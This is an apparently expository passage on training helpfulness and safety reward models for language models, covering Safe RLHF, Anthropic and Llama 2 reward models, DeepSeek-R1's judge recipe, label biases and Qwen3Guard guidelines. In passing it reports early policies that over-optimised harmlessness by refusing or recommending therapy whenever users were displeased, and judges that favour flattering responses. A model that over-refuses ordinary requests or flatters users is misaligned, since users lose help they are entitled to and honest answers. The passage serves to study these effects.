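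The phishing pair also shows that the conflict depends on which responses are available. A response that gives legitimate guidance keeps most of the safety of a plain refusal and is far more helpful. For the man with the confused mother, the equivalent would be explaining how a court can appoint someone to manage her money.

### Asking raters two questions

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A rater first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The rater then ranked the responses to a prompt twice, once for each quality. If somebody asks how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The same pairs therefore produced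 two datasets with different labels, one for each reward model. The safe-or-unsafe marks add information that the rankings lack, because the safer of two responses may still be unsafe.

Dai and colleagues also asked raters for a single overall preference between responses from their first round of training. Raters agreed 61.65% of the time on overall preference, 66.53% on safety and 69.00% on helpfulness. If guessing would produce 50% agreement, separating the questions raised agreement above chance from about 12 points to between 17 and 19. When the researchers checked samples of the labels, they agreed with at least 90% of the separate helpfulness and safety labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

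A policy trained on the single labels became clearly more helpful, but its safety improved much less than under Dai and colleagues' full method. The full method also constrains harm when optimising the policy, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The agreement rates are better evidence for asking separate questions.

Judging helpfulness separately from safety can feel unnatural, for example when raters must decide which answer better helps an aspiring serial killer. Dai and colleagues learned in early consultations that raters might struggle with this, so they wrote two guides with examples and kept only 70 of about 200 candidate raters after a test. Separate questions may also fail to make safety labels consistent when the material is harder to judge. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to prompts with images and found that annotators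 disagreed about safety because they focused on different parts of an image. The researchers added three grades of severity to reduce the inconsistency.

### What happened when Anthropic mixed the data

Anthropic had already collected the two kinds of judgment, but from different conversations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked one set of crowdworkers to seek help with ordinary tasks and choose the more helpful response at each turn. In a second task, called red-teaming, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers reversed these choices for training, so that the less harmful response counted as better.

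They then trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on 42,000 comparisons each. The share of helpfulness comparisons ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and the rest were safety comparisons. A reward model trained on only one kind did "significantly worse than chance" on the other, which means it was right less than half the time. A model trained only on helpfulness learns to favour the response that does what the user asked, which is often the harmful one on a red-teaming prompt.

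Mixing the data largely solved this problem, especially for large models, whose accuracy depended less on the exact proportions. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times the weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model but by only 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that a large reward model may first identify the kind of request and then apply the matching standard. Their data made this fairly easy, since the helpfulness comparisons came from ordinary requests and the harmlessness comparisons from attacks. Adding comparisons of summaries did not hurt the performance of large models, so the difficulty came from combining these two objectives in particular, not from training one model on several objectives.

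Bai and colleagues used mixed reward models, which cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, for reinforcement learning. Some early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A policy can score well on a red-teaming prompt with something like "I can't answer that", but scoring well on helpfulness takes real skill, so these policies over-optimized for harmlessness. The crowdworkers' task made this worse, because they always continued with the more harmful response and so produced conversations with almost no examples of a thoughtful refusal. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. A developer who uses a single reward model for both objectives therefore still has to set the balance between them, in this case through the choice of prompts.

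### The cross-test in Llama 2

For *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. They collected more than a million comparisons under separate guidelines for the two qualities, and tested both models on pairs of responses from both sets. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model gave the higher score to the response that raters preferred. "Clearly separated" pairs are those in which raters called one response significantly better.

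| Test pairs | Safety reward model | Helpfulness reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety, all | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Meta safety, clearly separated | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| Meta helpfulness, all | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| Meta helpfulness, clearly separated | 64.6 | 80.7 |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7 | 71.0 |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4 | 72.0 |

Each model did best on its own subject, but the safety model fell much further behind on the other's. It trailed by 7.0 points on the helpfulness pairs, while the helpfulness model trailed by only 1.7 points on Meta's safety pairs. On clearly separated pairs, the gaps were 16.1 and 4.4 points, respectively. Anthropic's data show the same asymmetry.

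The makeup of the safety dataset is part of the explanation. In 18% of its pairs, the preferred response was safe and the other unsafe. Both responses were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%. When both are safe, raters presumably choose mostly on general quality, which a helpfulness reward model can judge. The safety model was right on only 56.9% of these pairs, compared with 94.3% of pairs with exactly one safe response. Its average accuracy of 64.5% is therefore a poor measure of how well it recognises unsafe responses.

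The training data also favoured the helpfulness model. Its data included a substantial sample of safety comparisons, whereas only 10% of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. Bai and colleagues' unmixed models scored below chance on each other's subject, and the mixed data probably explains why these two models did not. The cross-test therefore compares two data mixtures and cannot show how models trained only on helpfulness or only on safety would perform.

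Touvron and colleagues suggest that the tension between helpfulness and safety may confuse a single reward model during training, and that using two models makes the task easier. On average, their helpfulness model was only 1.7 percentage points less accurate than their safety model on safety pairs, so it comes close to doing both jobs. The case for a separate safety model is stronger on the clearly separated safety pairs, where mistakes matter most. The helpfulness model's error rate on these pairs was 10.1%, nearly twice the safety model's 5.7%.

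### The case for separation

Separate models let a developer give annotators narrower instructions. Touvron and colleagues told their safety annotators to concentrate on adversarial prompts, an instruction that would not have suited annotators judging recipes or cover letters.

Two scores also show why a response did well or badly. Touvron and colleagues report that an explanation of how organisers set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, while a refusal to help cheat car buyers scored 0.20 and 0.95. They chose these examples to illustrate disagreement between the two scores, so the examples do not show how common it is. A single score of about 0.6 for both responses would hide that one might be dangerous and the other unhelpful. It would also hide possible errors in the safety model, since many readers would consider an explanation of a well-known fraud harmless.

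The models can differ in size and in training method. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a later system at Meta with a 70-billion-parameter helpfulness model and an 8-billion-parameter safety model, each with its own prompts. They added a third model to predict whether a user would react to a response with a heart, and trained it on single responses with yes-or-no labels, while the other two were trained on pairs. Users seldom give hearts to refusals, so the new model gave low scores to even justified ones, and filtering its training data barely helped. They left the bias in place and relied on the safety model to counteract it. Because the scores were separate, they could raise the weight on hearts from 0 to 0.1 and then 0.3, keep the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed, and measure how much the helpfulness and safety scores fell.

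When a safety policy changes but the standard for a good cover letter doesn't, a developer with separate helpfulness and safety reward models can retrain only the safety model. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) reduces the need for retraining with a safety reward model that takes the written policy as input along with the response. A developer can then tighten or relax the rules by editing the policy.

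### The case for a single model

A second model requires more computation and memory, although the increase may be small. In Han and colleagues' system, the safety model had only about a ninth as many parameters as the helpfulness model. Sending each prompt to just one of the models also avoids scoring every response twice, but someone has to decide in advance which prompts raise safety concerns.

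A stronger argument for using one reward model is that two would each have to learn some of the same knowledge, from overlapping data. Judging whether a refusal was necessary requires understanding what the user wanted and what a good answer would have contained, and so does judging helpfulness. Touvron and colleagues found that including 10% helpfulness data made their safety model more accurate, especially when both responses were safe.

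With a single model, the developer also doesn't have to tune a rule for combining scores, but the model still learns an implicit one from the proportions of the training data and from how raters weighed helpfulness against safety. Changing that implicit rule means retraining the reward model, whereas a developer with two scores can change the rule and retrain only the policy. A single model is therefore convenient mainly for a developer who already trusts the balance in the labels.

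### Whether newer single models still show the conflict

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, repeated the comparison on Anthropic's public data. They trained 54 small reward models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both. One of their tests, XSTest, includes both harmless requests that contain alarming words and harmful requests. The reward model should prefer an answer to the harmless requests and a refusal of the harmful ones. The table gives the average accuracy.

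| Training data | Should prefer an answer | Should prefer a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 91.4 | 11.5 |
| Harmlessness only | 5.8 | 98.7 |
| Both | 63.9 | 86.1 |

The specialists made opposite errors, and the mixed model did worse than the better specialist on each half. Two models would achieve 91.4% and 98.7% in practice only if the developer knew beforehand which requests were harmful, and XSTest contains alarming words to make that hard.

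Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the source of the conflict inside the networks. About half of the neurons most active in the helpfulness models were also among the most active in the harmlessness models, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on safety tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, far more than switching off neurons tied to one objective. When the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the helpfulness and harmlessness models into the mixed models, the two copies tended to push results on safety tasks in opposite directions. This pattern was almost absent on helpfulness tasks, so the evidence that the objectives compete for the same neurons is limited to safety tasks.

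Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness models beat their helpfulness models on some adversarial tests of helpfulness, in which the worse response looks more helpful than it is. The harmlessness models were right on only 17.8% of an easy set of ordinary instructions. Tanwar and Atanasova take the adversarial results as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust, but a model that gives lower scores to text that looks helpful would produce both results.

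Size again seems to reduce the conflict, though not in every model family. On held-out comparisons, the mixed SmolLM2 models fell short of the average of the two specialists by 6.1 points at 135 million parameters, 4.0 at 360 million and 1.0 at 1.7 billion. This fits what Bai and colleagues saw in models up to 52 billion parameters. The GPT-2 models, which are older, showed no such trend, and the largest had a gap of 5.9 points.

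For stronger reward models, the evidence is less direct. *RMB* (2024) is a benchmark with 37 kinds of helpfulness task and 12 kinds of harmlessness task, built from real users' prompts. *S2J* (2025) reports RMB scores for several generative reward models that each judge both objectives. Among those with 7 billion parameters, CompassJudger-2 scored 77.5 on helpfulness and 75.5 on harmlessness, and RISE-Judge scored 72.7 and 76.6. Neither collapsed as Tanwar and Atanasova's specialists did. However, nobody trained specialist versions of these judges for comparison, so judging both objectives may still lower their scores by a few points. RMB also tests the two objectives on separate tasks, which makes it easier to tell which standard applies.

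Policies trained for both helpfulness and safety still show a tension between the two. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), more than 30% of responses to safety prompts received the lowest of five helpfulness scores. Some of these low scores are unavoidable, because refusing a dangerous request means withholding what the user asked for. A larger reward model can be better at recognising such requests, but the safest response to them still won't be the most helpful one.

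One network can also produce separate scores for helpfulness and safety. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, compares a reward model that has a single output with one that has separate helpfulness and safety outputs on a shared network. The model with separate outputs predicted preferences more accurately. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) also uses one reward model with separate scores, in this case for safety, utility and honesty. This design shares knowledge and computation between the scores and keeps the trade-off between them visible. But retraining the shared network for a new safety policy may also change the helpfulness scores, and the developer still needs a rule for combining the scores.

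## Building the helpfulness reward model

A developer builds a helpfulness reward model in six steps: choose prompts, sample two or more responses to each, obtain a judgment of which response is better, discard unreliable pairs, fit a network to the rest, and test it on pairs held out from the fitting. Most of the effort goes into the data, but this section starts with the fitting because the harm a bad label does depends on how the network learns from it.

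### From comparisons to scores

Most developers fit the network with a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every response has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths. A letter of strength 3 would then beat a letter of strength 1 three times out of four. Writing the strength as $e^{r}$ lets the score $r$ be any number, positive or negative. If raters preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for the prompt $x$, the model gives that outcome the probability

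$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r(x,y_w)}$ gives the second. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability.

Fitting means finding the network parameters that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product, and taking the logarithm turns it into a sum. With a minus sign in front, each pair contributes a loss that training tries to reduce:

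$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the network scores the preferred letter 2.0 and the other 1.0, it gives the raters' choice a probability of 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. If the raters had chosen the other letter, the probability of their choice would be 0.269 and the loss 1.313.

The slope of the loss determines how strongly a pair pushes the two scores apart. Its size is one minus the probability of the observed choice, or 0.269 in this example. When the preferred letter already leads by 4 points, the slope is only 0.018, so the pair has almost no further effect. But if that pair is mislabeled, the slope is 0.982, and the scores are pushed in the wrong direction about 55 times as hard. Wrong labels on easy pairs therefore do damage far out of proportion to their number.

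To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, as Liu and colleagues explain in their statistical survey. This new layer, the reward head, computes a weighted sum of the numbers that the language model uses to represent the prompt and response (4,096 of them in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model). Training adjusts these weights along with the rest of the network. For Llama 2, Meta started its reward models from versions of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. A reward model with less knowledge might score a made-up fact higher than a true one.

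The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 101.0 give the same probability and loss as 2.0 and 1.0. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore changes nothing, and the constant can differ between prompts because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. This means the comparisons alone don't set a zero point for any prompt, and a score of 0 doesn't separate acceptable responses from bad ones. GRPO is unaffected because it subtracts the group's mean score. The missing zero point matters when a developer wants to set a threshold, as for safety, or add the score to another one.

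The comparisons determine the size of the differences between scores. If raters choose one kind of letter over another 73% of the time, a difference of about 1.0 fits best. If they always choose it, no finite difference minimizes the loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

### Grading how much better

A bare choice treats a slight improvement and a huge one alike. When Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023, its annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different variants of the model, chose one, and graded how much better it was. Meta turned the grade into a margin $m$, a lead that the preferred response should have:

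$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

With a margin of 1, scores of 2.0 and 1.0 differ by exactly the margin. The sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so the loss rises from 0.313 to 0.693, and the gradient on the scores nearly doubles. The table shows the larger of two sets of margins that Meta tried, with the helpfulness model's accuracy in per cent.

| Annotator's grade | Margin | Accuracy without margins | Accuracy with margins |
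|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 79.1 | 80.7 |
| Better | 2 | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 59.8 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 54.5 | 54.3 |

The margins improved accuracy slightly on clear pairs, but average accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 62.9%. They also pushed the scores toward two clusters at opposite extremes, which Meta flagged as a possible problem because algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed. The grades were more informative than the margins, because they showed that the reward model did little better than chance on pairs that annotators could barely separate.

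### DeepSeek-R1's recipe

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of annotators to compare responses. The prompts were non-reasoning questions from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data. Most of the procedure consists of precautions against errors in the labels.

| Step | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|
| The judge writes its own answer before comparing | Accepting a fluent but wrong response |
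| Four judgments per pair, with the positions shuffled | Favouring a response for where it stands |
| Keep a pair only if the averaged scores differ by more than 1 | Labels close to a coin toss |
| Match the lengths of preferred and rejected responses | Learning that longer is better |
| Train for one epoch, a single pass through the 66,000 pairs | Memorising particular pairs |
| Score only the final answer | Interfering with the reasoning before it |

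DeepSeek explains most of these steps, but not why it trained for a single epoch. Meta also trained for only one epoch, having found that longer training could lead to overfitting.

The judge's instructions in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* offer five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better". DeepSeek does not say how it turned verdicts into numbers, but suppose they count as 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. If the judge favors whichever response it reads first by one step, two equally good responses would get +1 in one order and −1 in the other, which average to 0 when each order is used twice. If DeepSeek drew each order independently, all four judgments would use the same order for one pair in eight. The average would then be 1 or −1, which still would not exceed the threshold of 1. On this scale, four verdicts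 of "slightly better" also average exactly 1, so a pair needs at least one "significantly better" to be kept.

The threshold removes unreliable labels, but it also leaves the reward model untrained on close pairs, the kind it most often has to score in use. Sixteen responses from one policy to the same prompt tend to be similar, and GRPO magnifies small differences in their rewards when it divides by the standard deviation. Keeping the close pairs might not help much, though, because Meta's model was close to chance on them.

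DeepSeek matched the average lengths of winning and losing responses across the whole dataset, but the network could still learn to favor a particular length for each type of prompt. For example, if longer responses usually won in creative writing and shorter ones in factual questions, the overall averages could match while the network learned both shortcuts. The judge's instructions to prefer concise responses offer some further protection.

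Under the judge's instructions, asking for clarification also counts as more helpful than answering on assumptions when a prompt is ambiguous. The response that asked what the brother had already offered might therefore win under this judge, even though it scored only 0.30 on the example rubric. One sentence in the instructions can shift thousands of labels, so whoever writes it has a great deal of influence over what the reward model scores as helpful.

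The paper writes the helpfulness reward as a function of two responses, A and B, but describes a head that predicts a scalar, so it is unclear whether the model scores responses separately or in pairs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that some reward models do take both responses as input, but GRPO needs a separate score for each response. Most likely, the formula describes training, where each example contains two responses, and the network scores one response at a time during reinforcement learning.

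### What human and model labels cost

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared what the same money buys from people and from language models. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30, based on wages reported by an earlier project. A synthetic comparison cost about $0.01, including the conversation, both responses and 32 judgments in random order. At these prices, DeepSeek's 66,000 pairs would cost about $86,000 from people and under $700 from models. The lower figure is based on a 32-billion-parameter judge, however, and DeepSeek-V3 is far larger.

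Banerjee and colleagues trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters separately on human and synthetic preference pairs. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. For $1,000, they could buy 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic data did at least as well as the human data at every budget the two shared, and most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars. Human data overtook it on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three base models. Splitting the $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

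This is good evidence about cost but weaker evidence about the labels. The datasets differed in both who wrote the responses and who judged them, and the policies also imitated the preferred responses before learning from the comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues modelled the synthetic conversations on the Anthropic dataset that supplied their helpfulness test, which may also have helped the policies trained on those conversations. Comparing the labels alone would have required people and models to judge the same pairs.

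### How often people and models agree

Several groups have compared how often human annotators agree with each other and with language models. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, and with language models on about 80% to 90%. The language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, Banerjee and colleagues found that their evaluation judge matched two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time, while the annotators matched each other 80% of the time. With so few comparisons, these differences could easily be due to chance.

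A model's label agrees with a person's about as often as a second person's would, but that doesn't make the two kinds of label interchangeable. People tend to disagree for different reasons, so some of their errors cancel over many pairs. If models agree with each other more than people do, they probably share some errors, which adding more model judges wouldn't remove. Shuffling the order of the responses and repeating the question remove only errors that vary from one judgment to the next.

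How often a model's judgments match people's also depends on how the developer asks for them. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tested a 405-billion-parameter Llama model on about a thousand examples per task. For helpfulness, the model matched human choices 68% of the time when it compared two responses directly, averaged over both orders, and 74% when it scored each response separately.

### How labels pass on a taste

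A comparison records which response was preferred but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that, as a result, if many preferred responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, a reward model may reward detail and politeness even where they played no part in the choice.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such features in a dataset behind many open reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response contained a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. If list formatting were the network's only input, the best-fitting bonus for a list would be log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points. A bonus of that size would decide the ranking in a group of letters whose scores otherwise differ by hundredths of a point.

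To test whether reward models had learned such bonuses, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses so that they differed mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The choices of reward models and language-model judges conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and for reward models the figure exceeded 50% on jargon and vagueness. On lists it was only about 15%, because people liked the lists too. The preference for lists may therefore partly reflect what people prefer in the data, but the preference for vague answers looks like an error.

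Language models that act as judges have strong preferences of their own. The three that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the more flattering response roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Written instructions may not prevent this. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) examines the choices Google's Gemma model made when guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

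A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour models trained on data from the judge or a closely related model, and that this bias is hardest to detect on subjective questions, where developers rely on reward models most. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), familiarity with particular models' styles accounted for only about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, but 4% to 16% for individual models. DeepSeek had reason to worry about this bias because DeepSeek-R1 was trained partly on the same supervised examples as its judge.

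Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward model's preference for exaggerated features by training it further on pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was the rejected one. The rate at which the model disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its accuracy on a standard benchmark changed little. This method helps only with features that somebody has already noticed.

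### An open recipe with human checks

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Skywork AI built the scalar reward models that Yin and colleagues and others later used in experiments. The company gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contained text written by language models, and many of the labels were poor. Most of the work was deciding which labels to trust.

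In the first stage, fewer than 20 trained annotators checked 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Language models labelled many more, using up to eight similar human-labelled pairs as a guide for each. After each of eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model, tested it on the human-checked pairs, and fetched new pairs similar to those it had difficulty ranking. They fetched eight new pairs for each one the model ranked wrongly, and three for one it ranked correctly with a probability of 0.731.

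The second stage needed no further human labels. One of its filters kept a pair only if the original label agreed with a reward model trained on human-checked data alone, and also with either the best reward model so far or the language-model judges. The two stages left 26 million pairs, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues used to train eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the ordinary pairwise loss.

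Their tests suggest that checking the preference pairs mattered more than adding more of them. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought no improvement over the small starting set. About 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of that version, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a separate test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added 0.9 points to the score they achieved alone.

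However, much of the benefit of the human labels depended on tools. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score rose to 72.1 when annotators also had notes on what the user probably wanted, and to 74.2 when they could also check facts with search engines and language models. People made the final decision in every case.

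Liu, Zeng and colleagues also measured how often different methods reproduced their human-checked labels.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The last method has an advantage in this test because its examples come from the same set of labels it has to reproduce. High agreement with those labels means it has learned Skywork's standard, which other readers may not share.

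The recipe also suits some kinds of helpfulness better than others. Information requests and coding made up 73% of the data, advice 11% and creative writing 4%. Annotators prioritized pairs with a fairly objective answer and discarded pairs when they could not decide which response was better. Many of the most informative comparisons for the letter to the brother might have been discarded, because careful readers can prefer different letters for good reasons (see "Limits that a better reward model does not remove").

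Still, better data reduced one of the biases described above. On test pairs where the worse response had the more attractive style, the new 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 49.3% for Skywork's earlier model of the same size. The earlier model was trained on the dataset that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined.

### Why the comparisons need refreshing

Even good comparisons go out of date once the language model starts training. If the reward model slightly overrates opening compliments, as in the earlier example, the language model may open every letter with three compliments after a few hundred updates. The reward model was not fitted to any comparisons between two such letters, so its scores for them are extrapolations. If raters compared a few of the new letters, they would probably mark them down for flattery, and refitting the reward model with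 those comparisons would correct the error.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the problem more generally. When a network is too simple to match human judgment everywhere, training concentrates its errors where data are sparse. The network that best fits the starting policy's responses is therefore usually not the one that best fits the current policy's. Collecting more comparisons of the old responses doesn't solve this.

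Their method refits the reward model on the old pairs but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likelier to produce. For a pair of responses, the weight before smoothing is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_1$ the one that wrote the responses. If the current policy is twice as likely to write each of them, the pair counts four times as much.

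They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter policy, using a large reward model in place of human raters. In one set of runs, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons with reference summaries, and the full method, which refitted the reward model twice, won 71.7%. But the full method also updates the KL penalty's reference model at each refit, and that change alone raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain. The weighting was also very mild, because the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. A pair a million times more likely under the current policy counts at most 1.4% more. The experiment therefore supports the general diagnosis better than it supports the weighting.

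Other methods use the policy's new responses without asking anyone to label them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports faster improvement when the reward model keeps adapting to the policy's latest responses. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's own scores to divide new responses into good and bad examples, then trains the reward model on them. This saves the cost of labeling, but it has the same weakness as letting a policy judge itself. If the reward model scores compliments too highly, only an outside judgment can correct it.

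Meta paid for human comparisons every week for Llama 2 and collected 14 batches. The first had 5,561 pairs and the last had 249,356. Before each round of tuning, Meta gathered new comparisons using the latest models. It held back 1,000 examples from each batch to check whether the reward models were still accurate. DeepSeek limited training with preference rewards to 400 steps, which left its policy less time to drift.

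New comparisons also become harder to make. As Llama 2 improved, annotators more often had to choose between two good responses, and the share of pairs they graded "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with annotators on only about 54% of such pairs.

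## Building the safety reward model

Raters who compare two responses for helpfulness can apply their own taste, and the helpfulness reward model learns a blend of many tastes. A safety label is narrower because it records only whether a response follows a set of written guidelines. The guidelines therefore have to be written before labeling can start, and vague wording in them causes errors in the reward.

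### Settling the guidelines

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team and includes the team's guidelines. A guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. Companies mostly use guard models to filter chatbot traffic, but the classification can also serve as a reward. Qwen's guidelines name and briefly define eight kinds of unsafe response: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, political falsehoods and copyright violations. Non-violent crime, for example, covers guidance on acts such as hacking or stealing.

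Categories alone aren't enough to label borderline cases. For example, a man might want his confused mother to sign over control of her savings. Coaching him on what to tell her and when to ask is plainly unsafe under guidelines like these, while explaining how a court appoints someone to manage her money is plainly safe. An overview of how swindlers win an old person's trust is harder to label, because it could help him cheat her or help his brother protect her. Qwen labels such cases "controversial", a third category that a developer can count as safe or unsafe.

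A safety classifier's score can depend heavily on whether controversial prompts count as safe or unsafe. On Aegis, a public set of labelled prompts, Qwen's 8-billion-parameter guard model had an F1 score of 91.4 when controversial prompts counted as unsafe and 76.0 when they counted as safe. An F1 score is high only if a classifier finds most of the unsafe items and raises few false alarms. On OpenAI's moderation set, the model scored higher when controversial prompts counted as safe (81.3) than when they counted as unsafe (68.8). The model's judgments were the same under both ways of counting, but the two datasets have different standards for what is unsafe. A developer who pools public safety labels without checking the guidelines behind them therefore trains on contradictory labels.

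Examples of the controversial class were scarce, so the Qwen team used disagreement between classifiers to label them. It split the training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked an example as controversial when the two classifiers disagreed. The label therefore marks examples near a classifier's decision boundary, which may not be the ones people disagree about.

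Chat models with safety training rarely write anything unsafe, so the team generated unsafe responses with models that had only been pre-trained. It also paired prompts with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", to keep the classifier from treating "make" as a warning sign. For examples without labels, it used a vote among several Qwen models.

Guideline writers also have to decide whether to judge the request or the response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's move from judging requests to judging responses. Under its earlier policy on wrongdoing, the model refused any prompt that resembled a request for criminal instructions. OpenAI's o3 model, trained to refuse in this way, fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused the same question when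 it was worded slightly more suspiciously. The newer policy judges a response by whether it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. It allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not highly actionable instructions. If a user states an intent to do harm, the model should still decline.

### Training on single responses

Once the guidelines exist, each labelled response can be a training example by itself. This is point-wise training. The network reads a prompt and a response and produces a number $z$, called a logit, and the sigmoid function turns it into the probability that the response is safe. A logit of 0 means 50%, and a logit of 2 means 88%. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label:

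$$L = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(z) & \text{if the label is safe} \\ -\log\,(1-\sigma(z)) & \text{if the label is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

If the network outputs a logit of 2, the loss is 0.13 when the label is "safe" and 2.13 when it is "unsafe". The gradient on the logit has a magnitude of 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so the update is about seven times as large when the label contradicts the prediction. As in pairwise training, a wrong label on an easy example therefore pushes the network strongly in the wrong direction.

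The point-wise loss is close to the pairwise loss, with a single logit in place of the difference between two scores. Adding 3 to every score leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, but in point-wise training it would turn a logit of −1, which means "probably unsafe", into 2, and the loss on every unsafe example would rise. The labels therefore fix a zero point that has the same meaning for every prompt.

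A safety reward model needs a zero point that separates safe responses from unsafe ones, because raters can rank two responses even when both are unsafe. Suppose one response coaches a man on persuading his mother and another explains how to forge her signature. A rater might call the coaching less harmful, and pairwise training would then raise its score relative to the forgery instructions without indicating that both are unacceptable. Helpfulness has no comparable threshold, but readers can still say which of two letters to a brother they would rather send.

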